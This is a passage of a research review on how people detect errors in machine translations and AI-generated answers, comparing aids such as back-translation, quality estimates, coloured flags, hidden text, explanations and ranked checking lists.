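People who don't know the source language may miss translation errors even when the English is strange. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to follow Spanish messages about where a fictional character had been. In one message the character had stepped on letters from many languages, but the translation began "Write letters", which pointed to the wrong picture. Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, while those with no Spanish noticed none, not even clumsy phrases such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Those with no Spanish often relied on the translations because they could not evaluate them, not because they believed them.

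This problem is more serious in hospitals. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The study used 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, translated into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and agreed on how much harm each could do.

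For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty physicians saw a *quality estimate*, a label from an automatic detector that rated the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. The label covered the whole sentence, so it indicated confidence but did not show where an error was. The other 35 saw the Chinese translated back into English by Google Translate.

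The researchers scored each decision by its confidence rating, counted as positive if the decision was right and negative if it was wrong. The scores appear to be percentages, so 100 would mean always being right with full confidence. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. It rose only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Physicians with quality estimates did better on adequate translations, and physicians with back-translation did better on inadequate ones.

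Back-translation caught far more of the harmful errors. Mehandru and colleagues published the results for six of the nine translations that could cause at least moderate harm:

| Subject of the instruction | Possible harm | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
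| Draining of a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The labels explain much of this gap. The life-threatening translation had the worst label, and most physicians who saw that label refused to use the translation. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, which meant that they kept most of the meaning. A translation can keep most of the meaning and still have a dangerous mistake in one word, as in the example about the tablets. Two of the nine harmful translations had the best label.

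Back-translation can introduce errors that make a good translation look bad, which may be why it did not improve decisions overall. The researchers had also chosen difficult sentences, and about a third of the translations could cause at least moderate harm. In an earlier study they cite, 8% of Chinese translations carried a risk of significant harm. At that rate, physicians would see many more good translations, and needless refusals would be more common. However, a refusal may take up an interpreter's time, while a wrong dose can injure a patient, so back-translation could still be the safer aid.

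The physicians had more confidence in the quality estimates (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), even though the quality estimates caught fewer harmful errors. When asked what they would like instead, they mentioned a simple verdict on whether the translation was correct and an explanation of where the errors were.

### Flags for people who know only the original language

Showing where the errors are did not help much in a later test of readers with little or no knowledge of the translated language. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 72 English speakers whether Spanish translations of 20 sentences about Covid-19 were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were safe. People decided first alone and then with one of four aids:

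- flags on the Spanish text from XCOMET-XXL, the trained detector in *QE4PE*, coloured by severity
- a short assessment of the translation by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions about the text, with answers from both the original and the back-translation.

For the leaflet, such a table might ask how often to take the tablets and show "twice a day" next to "twice a week".

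| | Flags | AI assessment | Back-translation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions before the aid | 59% | 63% | 60% | 66% |
| Right decisions with the aid | 65% | 69% | 72% | 77% |
| Right on safe translations, with the aid | 75% | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| Right on unsafe translations, with the aid | 55% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Only the gain from flags could easily have been due to chance. People who had wrongly approved an unsafe translation changed their minds 31% of the time after seeing flags, compared with 42% for back-translation, 47% for the question table and 53% for the AI assessment. After seeing the AI assessment, people also rejected about a quarter of the safe translations they had first approved, compared with 8% for back-translation.

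Only about 18 people used each aid, and most of the errors were artificial. The detector flagged an average of 1.43 spans per sentence, but Ki and colleagues do not report how many of the errors those flags covered, so missed errors may partly explain the poor result. The participants' comments suggest another reason. One called the flags useless because they did not show what the Spanish words meant. Another could not imagine them helping "anyone except people who already know Spanish".

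Back-translation improved decisions overall in Ki and colleagues' study but not among the physicians in the hospital study, which may be because the errors had different origins. Ki and colleagues used translations into which researchers had inserted errors, and translating the faulty Spanish back into English with Google Translate would usually expose them. In the hospital study, Google Translate had made the errors itself, and the same system can sometimes hide its own mistake by undoing it when translating back.

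A natural next step is to show each flag with a back-translation of the flagged words, so that readers learn where to look and what the patient or neighbour would read. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of the two aids, but neither study tested a combination.

Such a tool would still need a good detector, and serious errors in medical translations remain hard to detect automatically. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists check English translations of 310 German radiology reports by the commercial service DeepL. The radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, but found errors such as "multiple sclerosis" for "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of tissue. On 30 reports that all eight checked, none of the automatic scores, which included ratings by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, reliably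 identified the translations that needed review (AUROC 0.51 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance). A program trained on the radiologists' corrections was somewhat better at finding passages to check, with an AUROC of 0.73 for passages that at least six of the eight had changed. Seibold and colleagues intend its output for experts who can compare both languages, but have not yet tested whether it helps them catch more errors.

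## Which kinds of marking readers prefer and trust

The translators in *QE4PE* fixed more planted errors with flags, yet most didn't find the flags useful. Many studies of how flags should look have relied on people's opinions, often without giving them any errors to fix. In experiments at IBM, employees preferred answers with a colour on every phrase. They trusted the AI most when researchers had removed its false statements or made them vague. Such ratings can help designers choose between displays, but they are weak evidence of whether readers catch more errors.

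### Colouring everything or only the doubtful parts

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, showed 104 IBM employees an answer to a question about which films Beyoncé had acted in and with whom. The researchers had written the answer and made about half of it wrong. They swapped the release years of two films, called the spy comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary, and named Foxxy Cleopatra, the character Beyoncé played, as her co-star. They also showed participants a Wikipedia passage and asked them to treat it as accurate.

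Everyone first saw the plain answer and then six marked versions. The researchers had compared the answer with the source by hand and given each part a *factuality score*, from 0 (red) to 1 (green). They showed the scores in three styles:

- Every part of the answer had a coloured background.
- Only parts with a score below 0.5 had a coloured background.
- Every part had a coloured underline and its score as a number.

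Each style came in two versions, one that scored single terms and one that scored whole phrases. For example, the phrase "in the documentary film Austin Powers in Goldmember in 2003" contains two errors, "documentary film" and "2003". When each term has its own colour, the errors turn red and the title stays green. When the whole phrase has one colour, the errors make all of it redder.

Participants rated each version from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted the AI system that generated the answer, and on how easily they could determine the answer's accuracy. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports these results again, along with a second experiment in which another 104 employees saw an answer to either a medical or a human resources question. A language model wrote both answers, and the researchers then edited errors into them. Software scored each part of an answer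 by how close its meaning was to the correct original, which a real detector would not have.

| | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease, first experiment | Ease, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
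| Every term coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

People in the second experiment ranked all seven displays. The version with every phrase coloured had an average rank of 2.56, where 1 is best, and ranked significantly better than every other display. Colouring only the doubtful phrases came third at 3.62, and the unmarked answer was near the bottom at 5.14. In the first experiment, colouring every phrase also came first among the phrase displays, but its lead over the other marked versions was not significant.

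The IBM participants rated colouring every phrase higher for trust and ease than colouring only the doubtful ones, but by less than half a point, and none of these differences was significant. They may have liked seeing a score for the whole text. In the Accenture experiment, marks on confirmed text seem to have slowed writers down a lot, but the IBM participants didn't have to do any work with the answer, so the extra colour didn't slow them down.

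Marking single terms worked less well in longer answers. The Beyoncé answer had ten marked terms, the medical answer 17 and the human resources answer 39. In the second experiment, people found it significantly harder to judge accuracy when every term was coloured or had a number on it than when the text was plain. One participant wrote that "the numbers in colored bubbles makes the text difficult to read".

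There is only thin evidence for Do and colleagues' conclusion that colouring every phrase makes an answer easier to check than plain text. The gain was 0.45 points in the first experiment (p = 0.03, one of six comparisons with plain text) and a non-significant 0.22 in the second. People also always saw the plain answer first, so they could already compare it with the source before they saw any colours. That alone could have made later versions seem easier to check.

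### Higher trust in a half-wrong answer

Every marked version in the first experiment raised trust, as did all but one in the second, although the wording of the answer never changed. Even the highest average, 3.67, was below the midpoint of the scale, so people still distrusted the system, but less than they did without marking. They had some reason to distrust it less, since its errors were now marked. But the question was about the system that had generated the answer, which was as inaccurate as before.

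In the first experiment, average trust rose after people saw the scores among the 87 who had rated the plain answer's accuracy at the midpoint or lower, but fell among the 17 who had rated it higher. The second experiment had the same pattern. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores helped people adjust their trust to the answer's quality. Some of the shift may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people who give an unusually high or low rating to give a more average one the next time. A group that rated the plain answer twice would have shown how much of the shift was due to this.

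The 2024 paper also tested two displays that linked the answer to its source. One put reference numbers in the answer, pointing to numbered sentences in the Wikipedia text. The other highlighted the source passages the answer drew on. Trust rose from 2.63 with plain text to 3.40 with the numbers and 3.23 with the highlights, but the rating for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81 with either display. Participants said they felt overwhelmed and distracted. Do and colleagues recommend either display for raising trust, and suggest that designers let users turn it off, or leave it out if ease of checking matters more. Ease of checking surely matters more when an answer is half wrong.

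### Hiding doubtful text

Readers may find it odd to be shown a statement that software has flagged as probably wrong. Some programmers who saw flags on code they were likely to edit wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes". *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites this reaction as one reason to test hiding doubtful text instead.

Their 148 participants, also IBM employees, played journalists who had to write about people they had never heard of. Each read four biographies by ChatGPT, with a link to the Wikipedia article about each person. An average biography contained 34 separate facts, nearly 15 of them wrong according to human annotators. Participants saw one of five displays, which Do and Geyer illustrate with a single sentence (bold type stands in for colour):

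| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain text | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| Doubtful text in orange | He studied architecture **before moving to Paris in 1950** |
| Sound text in blue | **He studied architecture** before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| Doubtful text removed | He studied architecture [..] |
| Doubtful text made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s |

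To make the vague version, a language model reworded each wrong fact in less precise terms and merged it with the correct ones. The researchers then corrected the result by hand. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, using only the biography and the Wikipedia article. The statement, which could be right or wrong, came from the facts in ChatGPT's original text.

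| | Plain | Doubtful in orange | Sound in blue | Removed | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) | 2.26 | 2.46 | 2.48 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Rating of the text's correctness (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
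| Rating of its completeness (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |

Readers trusted the biographies significantly more when text was removed or made vague than with the other three displays. This made sense, because the researchers had taken out every fact that the annotators had judged wrong. It also makes the comparison uneven, because the other three groups read biographies in which more than two fifths of the facts were wrong.

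People whose text had parts removed or made vague judged statements significantly better than people who saw orange flags, but not significantly better than people who saw plain text. The paper concludes that hiding parts of the text calibrated trust better than plain text did, which goes further than its behavioural results support.

The poor result for orange flags is surprising because the flags covered exactly the facts that the annotators had judged wrong. Anyone who rejected the orange statements and accepted the rest would have made no mistakes, yet people in this group got a third of their judgments wrong. Some may have read the orange as emphasis, since people usually highlight what is important. The group also opened Wikipedia less often than the plain-text group, though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the flags discouraged people from checking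 without doing much to improve their accuracy.

Blue marks on sound text gave readers the same information as the orange flags, but the results barely differed from those for plain text. Do and Geyer suggest that the blue may have looked like an attempt to manipulate readers, or may have raised expectations that the text did not meet. They did not test orange and blue together, so their findings can't be compared directly with results for colouring every phrase.

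Hiding text would be riskier with a real detector. Suppose a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them wrong, and a detector with 60% precision and 60% recall removes 15 facts. Nine of those are wrong and six are right. The reader is left with 19 facts, six of them wrong, so the share of errors falls only from 44% to 32%. The reader also can't check the removed facts or notice that six were correct. If the detector had flagged the same 15 facts in orange instead, the reader could have looked them up and kept those six.

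Unlike vague wording, the "[..]" at least shows that something is missing. Vague wording can also still be false. If the man never left his own country, "another country in the 1950s" is false, just as "Paris" is.

Participants did not seem to mind the gaps much. Removing more than two fifths of the facts lowered the completeness rating by only 0.38 points, which was not a significant difference. Do and Geyer point out that the participants did not know the people in the biographies, so they may not have realised what was missing. Someone reading about a familiar subject, or looking for a particular date, would probably be less satisfied.

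Hiding suspected hallucinations makes most sense when the detector has high precision and the reader can do without an occasional correct detail. Do and Geyer accept that real detectors might remove valuable information, and they say their findings do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over it. Readers could then spot a false alarm, but only if they looked, and the experiment did not test this version.

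### A tool built from users' preferences

In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) used people's preferences to design a working tool. They took 17 features people had proposed in earlier research and built them into three clickable mock-ups of ChatGPT. Nine people tried all three while thinking aloud, named the features they found most helpful, and chose the best and worst in each category.

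Six of the nine participants named a drop-down menu of source links among their top features, and five named a slider for setting the minimum confidence of an answer. Coloured underlines on uncertain passages did well in the best-and-worst comparison, although three participants mistook them for typos or links. Hedging phrases came last in their category, partly because people overlooked them. Nobody chose the disclaimer, which participants said told them what they already knew. But first-person hedges and general warnings have each helped readers in at least one experiment, so choosing features only by popularity would exclude two that can help.

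The finished tool, HILL, sends a question to ChatGPT and then prompts the same model to fact-check its answer. HILL highlights possible errors in the answer and explains them in a side panel. Below the answer, it shows a confidence score and a button that opens a list of sources. The sources also come from the model, and about half of its links did not work in early trials, so HILL removes any link that doesn't open. A link that opens may still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

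Half of the confidence score comes from the model's own rating of its accuracy, and 30% from the number of errors it finds. The rest depends on the number of working links, the answer's political slant and signs of paid content. Slant and paid content may be good reasons for caution, but they don't make a statement false, as one of the nine participants said about political orientation.

Leiser and colleagues asked 17 people how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements about the HILL tool and ChatGPT. Agreement that the tool's validity was high averaged 6.00 for HILL and 4.82 for ChatGPT. Agreement that the interface drew attention to possible hallucinations averaged 6.71 for HILL and 3.65 for ChatGPT. All but one person also agreed that HILL made it easier to check supposed facts, though the researchers caution that participants may have wanted to please them.

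People also said they would be less critical of statements presented as facts in HILL (3.76) than in ChatGPT (5.12). HILL's answers came from ChatGPT, so they were no more reliable. Being less critical would make sense only if HILL caught nearly all the errors, and Leiser and colleagues warn of an "increased risk of overreliance if HILL misses hallucinations".

HILL missed many of them. The researchers asked it 128 questions from a standard collection, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. They counted a reply as right if it gave the correct fact or stated that the model had no answer.

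| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| No flags | 14 | 62 | 76 |
| Total | 38 | 90 | 128 |

HILL flagged 63% of the wrong answers, and 46% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Some false alarms may have come from statements it classed as subjective. Among the answers without flags, 18% were wrong, compared with 30% of all answers, so an unflagged answer deserved somewhat more trust than an average one, but far from complete trust. The confidence score was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaging 83.8 for right answers and 82.4 for wrong ones. One person interviewed later said a score of 77% was too low to rely on, which suggests that people would treat small differences as meaningful.

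HILL ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would make fewer mistakes and find more of them.

### When higher trust helps and when it harms

Whether higher trust in a tool like HILL is good depends on what people did before they had it. Two readers might give HILL the same high trust rating even if one now accepts fewer wrong answers than before and the other accepts more. Suppose the first reader used to accept all 128 answers, 38 of them wrong. If HILL persuades this reader to check the flagged answers, and each check reveals any error, only 14 wrong answers get through. Suppose the second reader used to check everything and accepted no wrong answers. If this reader stops checking unflagged answers, the same 14 get through, but the reader makes 76 fewer checks.

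Higher trust is good when the text is correct, as in the biographies with their errors removed. It is also good when the scores are accurate and readers act on them, because readers can then accept sound statements without checking each one. It is harmful when readers also trust errors that the detector missed or marked green. All three IBM experiments used answers that contained errors and scores that the researchers assumed to be accurate, so they could not show how the same displays would affect trust when the scores were wrong.

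A much larger experiment found that a mark can raise trust in wrong answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some answers were marked to show high or low confidence in the whole answer. People rated answers marked high-confidence as slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5), and the effect was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

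Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked them about trust again. The type of marker no longer had a significant effect on trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large one. Most studies of displays collect ratings from a single viewing, so their results may poorly predict what people think of a tool once they have seen it succeed or fail.

Trust ratings can also change without any measurable change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for asking questions about research papers, which showed the evidence for each claim. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but did not rely on the model measurably less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors.

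One argument for measuring preference and trust anyway is that a display can't help people who refuse to use it. Do and Geyer argue that people are less likely to use a technology they don't trust, and that making an AI appear uncertain could lead them to abandon it. The translators who decided to ignore their flags and read every sentence are evidence for the general point. But in the biography experiment, higher trust did not come with a significant increase in people's desire to use the AI, and none of the IBM experiments ran long enough to show what people would keep using.

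When displays help about equally, it is reasonable to choose the one readers prefer. But preference can't show that a display helps, because the one readers like best may not be the one that makes them most accurate. A better test would give people a display for several weeks of real work, let them switch it off, and count how many switch it off and how many errors they miss.

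## How much to tell the reader about each flag

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people deal with errors better when they get more information about each flag. In one, coloured flags improved people's answers to quiz questions, but adding written explanations did not measurably improve them further. In the other, people who could check only five statements wasted far fewer checks with a ranked list of explained flags than with a confidence label on every sentence.

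### Four displays with the sources at hand

Kamei and colleagues asked 12 people questions about fictional companies, so nobody could answer from memory. Each task had a five-minute limit and included an AI answer, a button that opened the source documents, and three multiple-choice questions. Everyone did 20 tasks with each of four displays.

One of the AI answers is about how a company connects its cloud networks. It begins correctly: the company normally uses a central hub and keeps direct links for special cases. The answer then contradicts itself by calling direct links the standard and the hub the exception. Later it announces that the company will phase out direct links, which the documents never mention. The four displays handled these two errors differently:

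- The plain display had no flags.
- The one-colour display flagged both sentences in the same colour.
- The two-colour display used one colour for statements that contradict the source and another for statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts.
- The explained display added a panel to the two colours. For each flagged sentence, the panel quoted a source passage and gave the reason for the flag.

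| | Plain | One colour | Two colours | Two colours, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 78.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Questions about contradicted statements | 70.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Questions about unverifiable statements | 72.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Questions about correct statements | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Source openings per 20 tasks | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 9.1 |
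| Seconds per completed task | 153 | 153 | 162 | 166 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 9% | 9% | 13% | 12% |

People answered significantly more questions correctly with each of the three flagged displays than with plain text. Adding the second colour or explanations made no further significant difference. Each person answered 60 questions per display and got about 13 wrong with plain text, nine with one colour and eight with each of the other two displays.

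The experiment was too small to show that explanations are useless. Given its margin of error, adding explanations to two colours could cause anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about four. The range for adding a second colour is from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

If the second colour helped, it helped mainly with contradictions. When a sentence is flagged as contradicting the source, the reader knows that the right fact is in the documents and that opening them should help. When a statement is flagged as unverifiable, the reader has to search for something that isn't there. The contradiction flags were also more reliable, since 50 of the 52 sentences flagged as contradictions were wrong, compared with 54 of the 71 flagged as unverifiable.

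The main experiment provides almost no evidence about how readers do when a detector misses errors, because its detector, GPT-5, missed none. It did include 19 false alarms, and at least 18 of the 37 answers without inserted errors had a flag. Kamei and colleagues told participants that flagged text was not necessarily wrong. In a later exploratory test, people did worse on answers whose labels the researchers had reversed.

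### Explanations that stand in for the source

People opened the source documents about a quarter less often with explanations than with two colours alone. The evidence for this drop is weak (p = 0.06), but an obvious reason for it is that the panel already quoted the documents. Some participants wrote that the explanations let them answer immediately or served as excerpts of the evidence.

The explanations may have added no accuracy because readers could get the same information without them. In the example about cloud networks, a coloured flag on the second sentence is enough to suggest that the first one is right. A reader who still doubts it can open the documents and find the passage that the panel would have quoted. The explanation saves a click but takes time to read, and people were no faster with it. Only the second colour clearly changed how long people took, making completed tasks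 about 11% slower after adjusting for differences between people and tasks.

Another possibility is that people were already doing about as well as they could. Kamei and colleagues looked for such a ceiling and found that harder questions did produce more errors with the explained display. But of the 70 questions that at least one person got wrong with this display, 49 were answered correctly by more than half of the people who saw them with it, so most were not impossibly hard. People still had some room to improve, though less than with plain text.

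After the experiment, participants still tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. Kamei and colleagues measured this tendency across the four displays with a statistic that came to 340. Random rankings would average 300, and the statistic would reach 360 if all 12 people had ranked the displays exactly by amount of information. A forced ranking can't show how much more useful people found one display than another, or whether they found any of them useful enough to want.

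The ratings people gave during the experiment were less clear. Average trust in the AI system was 4.3 out of 7 with plain text, 5.0 with one colour, 4.7 with two colours and 5.1 with explanations, but these differences could be due to chance. On average, people rated it easiest to judge whether an answer was correct with plain text (4.4), although they made the most mistakes with it.

A larger experiment also found higher ratings, fewer source openings and unchanged decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. For each claim, people decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a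 third saw no explanations.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were not significant, but the differences in how often they opened sources and in helpfulness were. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. One participant described the opposite: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

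Explanations can still be better than no help. In an online experiment with 97 people, *Fact or Fiction?* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations based on facts or analogies helped people detect made-up content, but required more time and mental effort than no explanation. Flags with explanations also did better than plain text in the quiz experiment. It remains unproven that an explanation adds much to an accurate flag when the source is one click away.

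### Five checks for a long answer

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller display with 18 participants aged 18 to 26. The participants imagined they were preparing background material for a group assignment. Each received a long AI answer about a person, an event or a scientific subject, and had to correct it before passing it to a teammate. They could check only five statements. For each one, they could open a Wikipedia page, ask the model that had written the answer or another model, rely on their own knowledge, or leave the question open.

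Everyone did the task once with U-Lens and once, on a different answer, with a simpler tool that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both tools used the same scoring program. It estimated the probability that a statement was supported from signals such as how uncertain the model had been about its least certain token. U-Lens then ranked statements by a priority score:

priority = 1 − estimated probability that the statement is supported

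Mei and colleagues fitted this program to 7,059 spans from other AI answers. GPT-5.4 had labelled the spans with the help of web searches. U-Lens applied the program to single words, phrases, sentences and longer passages. It also used a separate program to look for inconsistencies within the text. A participant in an earlier interview study had noticed one in an answer which stated that astronomers had observed something in 1054 but first detected it in 1968.

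Clicking on an item in the ranked list opened a card that described what might be wrong, what evidence would settle it and how to check. For example, the card might suggest that the answer had confused two locations. It did not include web search results, so the reader still had to find the evidence.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
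| Inspection precision | 50% | 92% |
| Right judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Time to carry out each check (minutes) | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |

Inspection precision appears to be the share of inspected statements that contained an error. All the differences in the table are significant except the ten-point gain in right judgments. With so few people, the margin of error on that gain is up to about 18 points either way.

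Several of these averages are impossible for 18 people making five checks each, but they fit 16 people exactly. Mei and colleagues do not report excluding anyone. If the figures come from 16 people, those 16 people made 80 checks with each tool. They checked correct statements 28 times with the sentence labels and twice with U-Lens. They made 50 right judgments with the labels and 58 with U-Lens.

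These counts show a larger benefit than the accuracy percentages do, if the researchers used the same list of errors for both measures. With U-Lens, people checked only two correct statements, so at least 56 of their 58 right judgments were about wrong statements. With sentence labels, people checked 52 wrong statements. They recognised at most 50 of those errors, and about 33 if they judged correct and wrong statements equally well. U-Lens probably helped people recognise many more errors, mainly because it led them to check more of the wrong statements.

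Even with U-Lens, people still failed to recognise at least 20 of the 78 wrong statements they checked, about a quarter. Some may have deferred judgment or found no clear evidence. Errors can therefore remain in the text even when a list directs people to the right statements.

### Why the ranked list looked so accurate

The 92% inspection precision is surprisingly high for the program behind it. The program had an AUROC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance) on test answers in which about a fifth of the spans were wrong. By a rough calculation, about 40% of the quarter of statements ranked most suspect would be wrong at that accuracy. Even if half of all the spans were wrong, only about 75% of that quarter would be.

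The texts in the experiment probably contained more errors than the test answers, since half of the statements people inspected with the simpler tool were wrong. Mei and colleagues had left out answers that were almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. They do not explain the gap, but the program that looked for inconsistencies may also have done well, or they may have used a looser definition of an error in the experiment.

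If only 40% of the listed statements were wrong, someone who followed the list would waste three of five checks on correct statements, more than the 1.75 that people wasted with sentence labels in this experiment. Someone would need to repeat the test with other texts to show that the saving in wasted checks is typical of ranked lists.

### When a ranking saves effort

Ranking flags is useful only when there are more of them than a reader can check. Suppose a detector flags 15 statements in an AI answer, six of which are wrong. Readers with time to check all 15 can find the six errors whatever order they check them in. If they have time for only five, they will find two errors on average by choosing flags at random, but four if the ranking puts four wrong statements among the top five.

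In the quiz experiment, the detector flagged one or two of the about six sentences in an AI answer, so readers had almost nothing to rank. People in the U-Lens experiment had to choose five statements from a much longer answer, and several complained that the simpler tool marked too many sentences for its labels to narrow the choice. One said that U-Lens spared them "the most basic priority ranking".

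Choosing the right statements to check matters more in longer texts. If a text contains two errors, checking five statements at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one when there are 20 statements, but only a 10% chance when there are 100. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports simulations in which a fixed number of random checks likewise became less informative as texts with few errors got longer. It recommends either checking more statements in longer texts or limiting their length. A good ranking of the statements can also help readers find more errors with the same number of checks, although the simulations did not test one.

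The order of evidence can matter too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), five computer science students checked 100 claims with one of two tools. One showed sentences of evidence in order of usefulness and let people stop when they had seen enough. The other showed a fixed selection. People reached the right verdict on 94% of claims with the ranked evidence, after reading an average of 2.5 sentences, and on 74% with the fixed selection, after reading an average of 3.9.

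Much of that gain may have come from letting people keep reading. The fixed selection left them undecided on 23% of claims, often because it did not contain enough evidence, whereas the ranked list could always supply another sentence. Five students are also too few to represent readers in general. Still, the result suggests that explanations could begin with the most useful passage and offer more on request.

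### Ranking, smaller spans and explanations together

Mei and colleagues can't show how much of the saving came from the ranking, because U-Lens also pointed to smaller pieces of text, explained them and recommended what to do. Half of the participants said U-Lens made the problem within a sentence more concrete. One said of labels on whole sentences, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" The scoring program was also somewhat better at rating words and phrases (AUROC 0.72) than whole sentences (0.65), so the smaller flags may have been more accurate as well as easier to check.

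Something besides the ranking seems to have saved people time. They finished 6.5 minutes sooner with U-Lens, and they saved about 4.3 of those minutes while carrying out the five checks, after deciding how to check each statement. A ranking helps people choose a statement, but it doesn't make a Wikipedia page quicker to search. Ten of the 18 participants said the guidance helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a page. Wikipedia checks took about three minutes with U-Lens and just over four with sentence labels, though some of the difference could be because people checked different statements with the two tools.

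Participants did not follow the guidance blindly. They took the main action U-Lens recommended in 43 of 90 checks, and the variety of actions was about the same with both tools. But eight people found the explanations too long or repetitive, and some said they read unmarked text less carefully.

The panel in the quiz experiment supplied the evidence, so it could replace a visit to the source, whereas the cards in U-Lens gave a suspicion and a plan for checking it, which could shorten the visit. Neither experiment showed that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to judge a statement. The quiz experiment measured a display's benefit in correct answers, while U-Lens's clear gains were mostly reductions in effort. Kamei and colleagues might have seen larger savings if they had let participants open sources only a few times.

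The studies also used different baselines. Kamei and colleagues included a display without flags and added information one step at a time. Mei and colleagues compared U-Lens only with labels on every sentence, so U-Lens could beat that baseline without being better than plain text. A clearer test would give people the same limited number of checks with plain text, flags alone, ranked flags, explained flags, and flags both ranked and explained.

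### Quotations, reasons and verdicts

An explanation can combine a quotation from a source, a line of reasoning and a verdict, and these do not have the same effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated them in an experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. One group had no help from the fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output or two opposing arguments.

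The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right on only about 60% of them, while people without help were right on 69.3%. Showing people search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help improved it significantly.

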